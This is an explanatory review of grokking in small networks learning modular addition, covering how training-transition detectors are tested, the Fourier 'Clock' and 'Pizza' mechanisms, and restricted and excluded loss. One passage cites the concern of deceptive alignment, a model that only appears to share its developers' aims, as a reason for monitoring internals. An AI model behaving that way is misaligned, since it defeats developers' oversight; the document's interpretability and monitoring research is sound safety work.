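# Testing training-transition detectors on modular addition, where the learned mechanism is known

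## Delayed generalization and what it takes to test a detector

A transition detector is meant to date a change in how a neural network works. It consists of a quantity computed during training and a rule for interpreting it. For most networks, nobody can check the date because nobody knows what changed inside them or when. Small networks that learn addition modulo a prime are an exception. Researchers have worked out the method some of them learn and have followed it as it forms, so they can compare a detector's dates with known ones.

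### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face, where five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock because the count starts again after 12 (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023, *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*). With modulus p, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For example, 60 + 70 modulo 113 is 17.

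The addition table for p = 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. An experimenter picks some of them at random, often about 30%, as the training set and keeps the rest as the test set. Training adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to fit the training set. The experimenter uses the test set only to check whether the network can add pairs it wasn't trained on. The network receives each number as a separate arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't indicate that 6 comes after 5.

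For every pair, the network gives a probability to each of the 113 possible answers. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which the right answer gets the highest probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over the pairs. A network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of ln 113, about 4.7, and a blind guess is right less than 1% of the time. Once the network gets every training pair right, training accuracy can't rise any further, but the training loss still depends on how much probability the network gives to the right answers.

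Most of these experiments also use weight decay, a training rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. In its common form, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate (the size of a step) and λ is the strength of the decay, and then adds an update that lowers the loss. With the common choice of η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the factor is 0.999, so a weight that gets no updates from the loss falls to about 2% of its starting size in 4,000 steps. On a toy task with strings of ones and zeros, Pearce and colleagues found that with too little decay the network never got past memorizing its answers, and with too much it learned nothing. Between these extremes, moderate decay led to delayed generalization, and stronger decay made training and test loss fall together.

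Grokking is generalization to unseen examples that comes long after the network has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it, in *Grokking*. In their main example, a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) learned division modulo 97 from half of the division table. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. Test loss got worse for much of that time. Zero aside, division modulo 97 is subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed, so the task is closely related to modular addition.

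Power and colleagues used no weight decay in that run, to show how late generalization can begin. On a different task in the same work, adding weight decay more than halved the data the network needed. The amount of data also strongly affects the delay. When the network learned to combine permutations from 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalization by 40–50%.

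Generalization is also delayed on modular addition, though less extremely. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), a network learning addition modulo 97 from a fifth of the table reached 100% training accuracy at step 1,000 and passed 99% test accuracy at step 33,000. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), transformers trained on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113 generalized after around 10,000 steps.

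### What a flat curve can hide

In such a run, the network keeps learning after its training curves flatten, so those curves alone are misleading. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 and chose in advance to examine steps 4,500 to 12,000. In that window, training loss varied by less than 8% and training accuracy stayed at 100%, while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90% in every run. They also fitted a new output layer to the network's internal features at various points, using only the training pairs. The new layer reached 90% accuracy on the test pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output layer did, so for much of the window the network had usable features that its answers did not yet reflect. Their training method takes steps of a fixed length however small the slope of the loss, so a network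 can change under a flat loss more easily than with ordinary methods.

In modular addition, a test set eventually reveals the change. For a large model, there may be no test for the ability in question, or the model may behave well in tests for the wrong reasons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite this as a reason to study model internals, arguing that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. A detector that works from weights, gradients or outputs during training could show researchers when to pause and inspect the model.

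Suppose a detector fires at step 6,000 and test accuracy rises at step 10,000. It may have picked up the first traces of the general method, or it may equally have reacted to the random starting weights shrinking under weight decay, which happens whether or not the network ever generalizes. Test accuracy does not show which explanation is right, because it is flat at step 6,000 in both cases.

Separating them takes evidence from inside the network. Nanda and colleagues provided it for their transformer, which adds by turning numbers into angles and rotating. They worked out this method from the weights and activations, then tested their account by removing frequencies. Removing the few that the method uses reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it. This evidence does not depend on the detectors under test, but the same method cannot be assumed in every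 network that learns the task. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, looked for the circular arrangement of numbers that goes with this method in a much smaller transformer and did not find it.

### Which event, and how early

A run with a known mechanism contains at least four events that a detector could be dating. The first is the end of memorization, when the network has fitted its training examples. Experimenters usually date this to the first logged step with 99% training accuracy. The second is circuit formation, when the part of the network that actually performs the addition is built. It starts while test accuracy is still poor and is not visible in the accuracy curves. The third is the rise in test accuracy, whose onset is the first logged step at which test accuracy reaches a stated threshold. The fourth is the end of cleanup, when the memorized solution is gone.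 Nanda and colleagues found that test accuracy rises sharply during cleanup, after the network has learned the general method.

A detector's lead or lag is the number of steps by which it fires before or after a named event. The number doesn't mean much unless the event is named, because the same alarm can lag one event and lead another. For example, if a run finishes memorizing at step 250 and has its onset at step 10,000, an alarm at step 8,000 lags the end of memorization by 7,750 steps and leads the onset by 2,000.

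Different quantities computed on the same kind of network can settle before or after the onset of generalization. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that the table of number representations at the network's input keeps compressing for 10,000 steps or more after the network has generalized. Truong contrasts this with a Fourier-based measure by Sivasankar that reaches its final level some 500 to 3,000 steps before the onset. A run that stops soon after the onset is therefore too short to show when the compression ends.

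A detector can still miss the event in a run where it happens, or raise a false alarm in a run where it never does. Loosening the rule for firing reduces misses but increases false alarms. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) measure this tradeoff in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. Their detector fits a simple forecast to the network's recent outputs and fires when the forecast is badly wrong. They tested it on five runs that grokked and twelve that did not.

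- With an alarm at five times the baseline error, it caught all five and also fired in eleven of the twelve.
- With an alarm at twenty times the baseline, it caught two and fired falsely in three.
- With the rule they settled on, ten times the baseline in two consecutive windows, it caught four and fired falsely in six.

The median lead under that last rule was 1,068 steps, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426. Wang and colleagues computed it only over the runs that the detector caught, as is usual, so missed runs do not lower it. A detector that catches only one run in ten, but catches it very early, can therefore have a long average lead. On another set of seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), the same rule raised almost no alarms and caught no runs.

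### How one run can give seven different answers

A detector's lead also depends on the logging interval, the baseline window and the accuracy threshold. In an invented run, test accuracy first reaches 10% at step 7,600, 90% at step 9,100, 95% at step 9,400 and 99% at step 10,300. The detector's signal stays at 1.0 until step 4,000, then rises steadily by 0.25 every 1,000 steps. The detector fires when the signal reaches twice its average over a baseline window at the start of training. In the first row of the table, the experimenter logs every 100 steps, averages the signal over the steps before step 4,000, and sets the accuracy threshold at 95%. Each later row changes one of these choices.

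| Choice | Detector fires | Onset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting choices | 8,000 | 9,400 | leads by 1,400 |
| Accuracy threshold 90% | 8,000 | 9,100 | leads by 1,100 |
| Accuracy threshold 99% | 8,000 | 10,300 | leads by 2,300 |
| Logging every 1,000 steps | 8,000 | 10,000 | leads by 2,000 |
| Logging every 2,500 steps | 10,000 | 10,000 | no lead |
| Baseline before step 6,000 | 8,700 | 9,400 | leads by 700 |
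| Baseline before step 8,000 | 10,000 | 9,400 | lags by 600 |

The network is the same in every row. An alarm at step 8,000 comes 400 steps after the 10% mark, when test accuracy has visibly started to move, so even the lead of 2,300 steps gives no warning to someone watching the test set.

Published studies differ in all three choices. Wang and colleagues put the onset at 99% test accuracy, while Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, uses 95%, logs every 100 steps and takes the baseline from step 3,000. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, show that the logging interval alone can change the measured onset. They trained one type of network twice from the same three seeds. All three runs had their onset at step 2,000 when logged every 500 steps, but with logging every 50 steps the onsets were no longer all the same and averaged step 1,667. Smoothing adds a separate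 error. Their rule for finding the steepest fall in a curve averages over five logged points, and it placed a sudden drop in an artificial curve two logging intervals too early, which is 500 steps when the interval is 250.

The length of the baseline window can determine the lead rather than just shift it. Mehendale and Chopra tracked how closely the weights of each hidden unit resemble a single wave. Their detector fired when this measure rose three standard deviations above its baseline average. In their simple layered networks, a window of 2,500 steps gave a median lead of 10,000 steps, while windows of 5,000 and 10,000 steps gave leads of 7,500 and 2,500. The measure had been rising all along, so the detector fired almost as soon as the window closed, and the lead was the onset minus the length of the window.

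### One run and many

Even with every choice fixed, a lead from one run is weak evidence, because many things change during training and almost any of them will come some number of steps before or after the onset. Golwala tracked a running average of the gradient (the slope of the loss that drives each step) in eight runs on multiplication modulo 97. It led the onset by 1,900 to 2,300 steps in three runs and lagged it by 300 to 6,500 steps in the other five. A researcher who ran only the first two seeds would have reported a steady lead of over 2,000 steps.

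Results from single runs are also fragile. Ootani trained a transformer with 11,856 weights and dropped three single-run findings after repeating them over many seeds, including the finding that running on a graphics processor suppresses grokking. Changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers and hence the rounding, flipped the outcome in 49 of 300 comparisons with the same seed, but did not detectably change the overall share of runs that grokked.

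Testing a detector on many runs is most useful when their onsets are far apart. Mehendale and Chopra's 29 grokking transformers had all memorized their training data by step 250, but their onsets ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. A signal tied to memorization, or to the fading of the starting weights, should appear at about the same step in every run, while one tied to the onset should move with it. The steepest fall in the effective rank of one weight matrix (roughly, the number of directions the matrix uses) moved with the onset, with a correlation of 0.99. Its distance from the onset varied by about 500 steps from run to run, compared with more than 4,200 for its distance from the end of memorization.

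Comparing runs of the simple layered networks could not have shown whether a signal tracks the end of memorization or the onset, because memorization ended near step 9,100 and the onset came near step 12,600 in every run, each within a few hundred steps. A signal at a fixed distance from one was therefore also at a nearly fixed distance from the other. A signal that moves with the onset can still come after it, as the steepest fall in rank did in the transformers, by about 900 steps on average.

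## The addition algorithm inside the trained network

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed adds numbers by rotating through angles, like the hand of a clock with 113 positions, and it uses several such clocks at once. They call the method Fourier multiplication, after Fourier analysis, which breaks functions into waves.

### From numbers to angles

Each dial places the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. At k = 1, consecutive numbers are next to each other. At k = 14, adding one moves 14 places round the dial, about 45 degrees, so the numbers occupy the same 113 places in a different order. Frequencies k and 113 − k give mirror-image dials, so only 56 are different. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies, called its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

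The network receives a, b and an equals sign, and for each key frequency it goes through three steps.

1. A table at the input, the embedding, turns each number into a list of 128 values. These contain cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second, which fix the two points on the dial.
2. The middle layers combine the two points into one that stands for the sum:
   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
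   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output layer compares that point with every candidate answer c from 0 to 112:
   - cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The last expression reaches its maximum of 1 only when c equals a + b modulo 113. For each candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the weights can store, so the output layer can compute the expression without multiplying variables together. It then adds the results for all key frequencies to get the candidate's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability.

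Step 2 is harder because it requires multiplying something that depends on a by something that depends on b, while most of a network's operations are weighted sums. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, can produce such products because it averages information from a and b using weights that also depend on a and b. The network has four attention heads running in parallel. Two of them form products, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two have weights that add up to almost exactly one for every input, so together they only amplify all five frequencies.

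The next layer, which has 512 neurons, must therefore form the products at 14, 41 and 42. Each neuron applies ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves other inputs unchanged. Later studies of simpler networks showed that the bend at zero can take the place of a multiplication.

### A worked example

For example, 50 + 80 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, 50 is at 70.1 degrees and 80 is at 328.1 degrees. These angles add up to 398.2 degrees, or 38.2 after subtracting a full turn. That is the angle for 17, so 17 scores 1. But 9 is at 41.4 degrees, the next position around the circle, and scores 0.998.

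The other frequencies separate the two. The table gives the scores of three candidates, with all five frequencies weighted equally for simplicity.

| Frequency | 17 (right) | 9 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

At frequency 35, 9 lies almost opposite the right answer, 17, and its total is about 1.4. The wrong answers with the highest totals are 33 and 1, both 16 away from 17, at about 2.6 each.

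With frequency 14 alone, 17 would still have the highest logit, but only by a small margin. Probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so a network with only frequency 14 would have to multiply its logits by about 4,500 to make every wrong answer at least a thousand times less likely than 17. With all five frequencies, a factor of 3 is enough. Larger factors require larger weights, which weight decay keeps shrinking.

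### The evidence from the finished network

Nanda and colleagues started with the periodic patterns in the network. Only six of the 56 frequencies have appreciable strength in the embedding. Attention weights and neuron activations vary periodically with a and b. The logits, written as a sum of two-dimensional waves over the whole addition table, have 20 significant components out of 12,769, four for each key frequency. There is no reason to expect a lookup table of memorized answers to be concentrated in so few components. But periodicity alone doesn't prove that the network uses these waves to compute its answers, and one of the six embedding frequencies plays no significant part in the later layers.

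The output weights show what the network does with the other five. The matrix of these weights, which maps 512 neurons to 113 logits, is very nearly of rank 10, although its rank could be as high as 113. The ten directions are one cosine and one sine for each key frequency, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons' activity along each direction and found that cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93–98% of the variance. So the neurons have already combined a and b, and the network does not carry separate waves for them all the way to the output. A weighted sum of the five terms cos(w(a + b − c)) explains 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

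Most neurons work mainly with a single frequency rather than mixing all of them, which such a fit alone would not show. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. Their outgoing weights follow the same pattern. For example, the 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 feed only waves of frequency 14 into the logits. The formula fits the remaining 79 neurons less well.

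The evidence so far is only descriptive. The waves could have been a by-product, with leftover memorization producing the answers, so Nanda and colleagues altered the network and measured the loss again. The intact network had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

| Change to the network | Effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | rises 3% |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons | falls 77% |
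| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | falls 70% |
| Keep only the ten output directions | falls 50% |
| Remove the ten output directions | rises to 5.27 |

A loss of 5.27 is worse than the 4.7 of a network that spreads its probability evenly. Removing any single key frequency also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The large percentage improvements are small in absolute terms because the loss was already close to zero, so the discarded parts added only a little noise. Nanda and colleagues went on to compute the loss throughout training with the key frequencies kept (restricted loss) and removed (excluded loss).

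### How general the mechanism is

Four more transformers, trained with the same settings from other random seeds, used the same method with different frequencies. One used 40, 44 and 53, and another used 2, 9, 19 and 31. In all four, removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss, while removing the key frequencies raised it to at least 6.5. Nanda and colleagues also found versions of the method in every other transformer they trained with weight decay that generalized, including some with two layers and some with moduli 53 and 109. The match wasn't always close. In a network trained on 80% of the table, which used two frequencies, the cosine formula explained only 64% of the variance in the logits, although test accuracy was above 99.95%.

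Attention isn't essential. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task in a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs. A neuron with frequency k computes

(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))²

where φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed shifts. Expanding the square gives a wave in a + b, along with unwanted waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. The neuron's output weight for candidate c is cos(wc + φ₃), with φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. Under that condition, every neuron contributes a cos(w(a + b − c)) with no shift left in it, so these terms reinforce each other. The unwanted terms keep their random shifts and largely cancel when there are many neurons. In networks that Gromov actually trained, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered tightly around zero, so training finds approximately this solution. Unlike Nanda's transformer, Gromov's network uses all the frequencies.

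Squaring produces the needed product directly, but ReLU can produce it too. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 23, then swapped the activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, which is chance, with a linear function or a cube. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the network relies on the |x| term to add.

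He et al. also explain where each neuron's frequency comes from. Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. In their analysis, which assumes these weights are small, all the frequencies in a neuron grow in parallel, and one that starts out strong, with its input and output waves nearly aligned, outgrows the rest. If this also holds for transformers, chance differences in the starting weights determine the key frequencies, which is consistent with these frequencies changing from seed to seed.

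### Clock and Pizza

If an absolute value can replace a product, a network may not need to compute the angle of the sum exactly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, which always gives a and b equal weight and so cannot multiply them. The researchers named the method of Nanda and colleagues the Clock and found a different one, which they named the Pizza, in the networks with constant attention.

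The Pizza method averages the two points on the dial. The midpoint usually falls inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network then only has to identify the line, or the pair of thin slices around it. Absolute values are enough for that, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Candidate c gets the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

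The Clock's score is the second factor alone. The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as a and b move apart on the dial. With the five frequencies from the worked example, the Clock gives the right answer, 17, a score of 5 whichever pair produced it. The Pizza would give it 5 for 65 + 65, 3.9 for 50 + 80 and 2.4 for 8 + 9. When two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on a dial, their midpoint is close to the centre and that dial is almost useless, so the network depends on the others. When Zhong and colleagues cut one Pizza network down to a single dial, its accuracy dropped to 32.8%. With three dials it reached 91.4%.

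*The Clock and the Pizza* separates the two methods mainly by checking whether the right answer's logit depends on a − b. The logit clearly depended on a − b in the paper's example network with constant attention, and the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits of each isolated dial, against about 75% for the Clock formula. When the paper's experiments blended constant and ordinary attention, networks shifted from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks shifted at a higher share.

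Many networks fitted neither description. Among the transformers that reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had embeddings that passed a test for circular structure. The test requires the four main directions of the embedding to be almost perfect waves, so some networks may have failed narrowly. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain these arrangements.

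### The case for a single algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that these methods are variants of one procedure, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder allows a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both sets. A neuron in a trained network is less exact, because it is active for a band of numbers that lie close together on its own dial. Neurons with different frequencies have differently scattered bands, and the answer is the number where the bands overlap most.

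The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that if m frequencies are drawn at random and weighted equally, the right answer beats every other candidate by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, an even chance (ρ = 0.5) of a margin above a tenth of the top score (δ = 0.1) takes four frequencies. The five transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained with their main settings had three to five. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of n, and in experiments over a wide range of moduli the number of frequencies grew that way too.

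A follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), directly challenged the Clock. It examined the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock, looking at the inputs to its neurons before ReLU. For a given frequency, these inputs formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza network, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. In a comparison of 703 trained networks, the two kinds of attention produced nearly identical patterns, and the paper concludes that the pure Clock doesn't occur naturally.

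Some of this conflict with the original account arises because Nanda and colleagues fitted their quadratic formulas to the neurons' outputs, while the later studies describe the inputs. A ReLU neuron that receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b can produce an output containing their product. The two attention heads that form products before the neurons are harder to reconcile with a pure disc. The follow-up's networks were also trained under different conditions, on 90% of the table for modulus 59 and with very weak weight decay. In the runs modulo 113 by Nanda and colleagues, networks trained on 60% or more of the table generalized immediately.

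It is reasonable to call all of this one algorithm if "algorithm" means the general plan of using a few dials and choosing the candidate on which they agree. Networks still differ in the dependence on a − b that Zhong and colleagues measured, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why some networks use a handful of frequencies and others use them all.

### What a new run inherits

A detector test that repeats the original setup can assume the general form of the final network, provided that the run generalizes. The network uses a few frequencies, turns them into waves in a + b, and compares these with every candidate answer. All five seeds ended with this form. For other small transformers with weight decay and a trainable embedding, it is only a good first guess, because Zhong and colleagues found many non-circular embeddings and Ootani found no circle in a much smaller transformer.

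The experimenter has to find the key frequencies again in every run, by taking the Fourier transform of the finished network's output weights and listing the frequencies that stand out. Removing those frequencies from the logits should raise the loss to chance level or above, and removing everything else instead should leave it low. Checking only that the weights look periodic is not enough, because Mehendale and Chopra found that hidden units also became more periodic in every network that never grokked. If the architecture is different, the experimenter also has to check for the Pizza algorithm's dependence on a − b and for a solution spread over most frequencies, which is typical of networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding.

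The time at which the learned structure forms in one training run can't be assumed to hold for another. For a class of wide networks with squared activations, the solution with the largest margin between right and wrong answers has been proven to consist of single-frequency neurons. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out that the proof describes this solution but doesn't establish when the structure forms. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) adds that training need not discover Fourier features merely because they can solve the task. The timing can also depend on the layer. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the output weights typically look organized before the embedding has settled, so detectors applied to different layers may give different times and both be correct.

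The delay between memorization and generalization also needs checking, because it does not occur in every setup. Nanda and colleagues had to raise the weight decay from 1 to 5 before their transformers generalized with modulus 53. With modulus 401 and 30% of the addition table as training data, the transformers generalized immediately, so there was no delay in which a detector could give a warning.

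## Restricted and excluded loss in the original run

After Nanda and colleagues identified the waves that the finished transformer uses, they used its saved weights to measure how much it had relied on those waves at each stage of training. Their two measures, restricted loss and excluded loss, change during the thousands of steps when training and test loss barely move.

They trained the one-layer transformer for 40,000 steps on 30% of the addition table for modulus 113, which gave 3,830 training pairs and left 8,939 for testing. They used AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts each weight's step size based on its recent gradients and applies weight decay separately, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Every step used the whole training set, so each step is one epoch (a full pass through the training data) and the choice of examples adds no noise.

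In *Grokking Modular Addition*, Balcells (2024) reanalyzed the saved weights. Training loss fell below 10⁻⁶ in just over 1,000 steps. Test loss began to fall sharply shortly before step 10,000 and reached the same level around step 14,000.

### Computing the two losses

An experimenter can compute both losses from any checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) without changing the network itself.

1. Run the network on all 12,769 pairs. For each candidate answer c, the logits form a square table with a row for every a and a column for every b.
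2. Write each table as a sum of two-dimensional waves. In one dimension there are 113 building blocks: a constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines. Multiplying a block in a by a block in b gives a two-dimensional wave, so there are 113 × 113 of these. This two-dimensional Fourier transform loses no information, because adding up all the waves in the right amounts restores the table exactly.
3. Set some of the amounts to zero. For restricted loss, keep the constant and 20 key-frequency waves, and drop the rest. For excluded loss, drop the key-frequency waves and keep the rest.
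4. Add the remaining waves together to get the altered logits, and compute the cross-entropy loss from them.

The 20 waves are products of sines and cosines in a and b, four for each key frequency w. The four products combine into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).

Excluded loss is an average over the training pairs only, because it is meant to measure how much of the network's success on them comes from memorization. The choice of pairs makes little difference to restricted loss. Balcells computed it on the training pairs and on all pairs, and the two curves were identical. A wave in a + b has the same value for every pair with the same sum, so its value doesn't depend on whether a pair was used for training.

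Excluded loss still depends indirectly on the test pairs, because the Fourier transform uses the network's outputs for the whole table. The transform doesn't use the correct answers to the test pairs, but it requires a task with few enough inputs to list. Mehendale and Chopra, who timed both losses in 29 runs, avoided this requirement by applying the transform across the candidate answers, separately for each input.

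Implementations also differ in which components they keep, so the absolute size of a restricted loss is hard to compare between studies. Balcells kept just the waves in a + b, two for each key frequency, and the finished network's loss fell from 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. When Nanda and colleagues kept all 40 components that involve the key frequencies, the loss fell by only 70%. Some of those 40 vary with a alone, b alone or a − b, and these contribute nothing to the right answer.

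### Why memorized answers survive the removal

Nanda and colleagues expected memorized answers to be spread over the whole set of waves, in which case removing a few does little harm.

In a simplified example, a network that has only memorized gives the right answer a logit of 20 on every training pair, and every other logit in the table is 0. Removing the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies lowers the 20 to about 19.5 on average and shifts the wrong answers' logits by less than that, so the loss on the training pairs stays below 10⁻⁶.

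If a network has only the general solution, its logits contain only the key-frequency waves. Removing those waves gives every candidate answer the same logit, so the loss is 4.7.

During the transition, the network uses both memorization and the general waves. Suppose the memorized logit shrinks from 20 to 10 and then to 5, while the general waves grow enough to make up the difference. Training loss stays close to zero because the two parts together still give the right answer. Excluded loss rises to about 0.007 and then to about 0.6 because it measures how well the memorized part performs alone. Excluded loss can therefore show a gradual change of method while training loss stays flat.

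The same example shows a weakness of restricted loss. Keeping only waves in a + b averages the outputs over all pairs with the same sum, so the filter spreads memorized answers to pairs the network has never seen. The filtered logits would rank the right answer first for nearly every pair, though by only about a quarter of a point, even though the network has learned nothing general. Restricted loss would be about 4.2 instead of 4.7. A small dip in restricted loss is therefore not evidence of a general circuit, and restricted accuracy, which Nanda and colleagues also plotted, is even easier to misread.

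### The three phases

Besides these losses, Nanda and colleagues tracked the sum of all squared weights and the Gini coefficient of the Fourier frequency strengths in the embedding and in the output weights. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few dominate. If five of the 56 frequencies were equally strong and the rest were zero, it would be 0.91.

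They divided the run into three phases, followed by a stable period that lasted until the end of training.

| | Memorization (steps 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (steps 1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (steps 9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls quickly | flat | settles slightly lower |
| Test loss | stays high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | stays high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
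| Gini coefficient | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

During memorization, excluded loss falls along with training loss, as expected if the network isn't yet using the key frequencies. Around step 1,400, excluded loss starts to climb while training loss stays flat, so the network is relying more and more on the general method to fit its training pairs.

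Nanda and colleagues attribute this change to weight decay, which penalizes large weights. The general solution can reach the same training loss with smaller weights, so the network moves towards it. In Balcells's analysis, the sum of squared weights was about 3.5 times larger just after memorization than at the end of the transition.

The main finding is that the general circuit begins to form thousands of steps before the network can answer unseen pairs, and that test accuracy jumps during cleanup. Excluded loss starts to rise about 8,000 steps before test loss starts to drop.

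Test loss stays high in the meantime because the memorized solution is still there. It was never fitted to the unseen pairs, so on them it adds arbitrary amounts to the logits and outweighs the general circuit. Balcells found that test loss during the transition was 10,000 to 100,000 times higher than restricted loss, so keeping only the key waves would have removed nearly all of the error. After the transition, the ratio was about 230, and both losses were tiny.

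It would be too strong to say that the circuit was complete by step 9,400. Restricted loss was still falling, and other parts of the network were still changing:

- In the embedding, two key frequencies were faintly visible by step 200 and all five by step 7,000, but their strengths did not settle until about step 18,000.
- Attention began to give a and b equal weight only around steps 9,000 to 10,000.
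- Most neurons came to respond almost exclusively to a single key frequency during the transition itself.

Balcells reports all three. A newer run with similar settings, 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, shows the same overlap for individual frequencies. For each of the run's four final main frequencies, 575-lab measured how cleanly the embedding arranged the numbers in a circle, with a baseline of about 50%. The four frequencies passed 90% on this measure at steps 4,100, 8,400, 9,600 and 10,300. Test accuracy reached 90% at step 10,017, so the first circle was clean less than halfway to the onset and the last became clean only after it. "Circuit formation" and "cleanup" are better understood as the main activity of each period than as separate, consecutive stages.

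### What the dates can and can't support

Nanda and colleagues placed the phase boundaries by looking at the same curves that the table describes, and gave no numerical rule for where a phase begins. Crediting excluded loss with detecting the start of circuit formation at step 1,400 is therefore circular, because its rise is part of the reason for putting the boundary there. Validating the date would require evidence other than these losses that the circuit began to form at that step.

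Comparing restricted and excluded loss with test loss avoids this circularity, because test loss uses the network's unfiltered outputs and could have fallen before restricted loss did. So the finding that they change before test loss is a real result, even though the boundary between the first two phases is a matter of judgment.

A loss that changes before the jump doesn't necessarily give a useful warning of it. In all five seeds, memorization was complete by about step 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times. If excluded loss starts to rise as soon as memorization ends in every run, the start of that rise is of little use for predicting how long the rest will take. Any warning of the jump has to come from how far the loss has risen or how fast it is rising. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will happen. Their losses change fairly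 smoothly beforehand, and they have no theory of the level at which the jump occurs.

Both losses also require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the output weights of the finished network. Someone monitoring a new run at step 5,000 would not yet have these frequencies.

The 575-lab run illustrates why it would be difficult to guess early which frequencies the network will keep. If all 56 frequencies were equally strong, each would have 1.8% of the embedding's total. At step 1,000, the four frequencies that the network eventually kept each had between 2.2% and 4.7%. Frequency 6, which it did not keep, grew to 2.8% by step 9,000 and had almost disappeared by step 15,000. Frequency 25 reached 7% at step 12,000 and then also faded.

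Training an identical network first would not solve the problem either. An earlier 575-lab run with the same configuration, seed and data split ended with five frequencies instead of four, including frequency 6. 575-lab attributes the discrepancy to tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor that grew over 40,000 steps.

Choosing the frequencies in hindsight, from those the network kept, also makes it almost certain that restricted loss ends low and excluded loss ends high. Frequencies that helped for a while and then faded count as noise in restricted loss, even at the steps when the network was using them. Another problem is that a run that never generalizes may have no key frequencies to remove.

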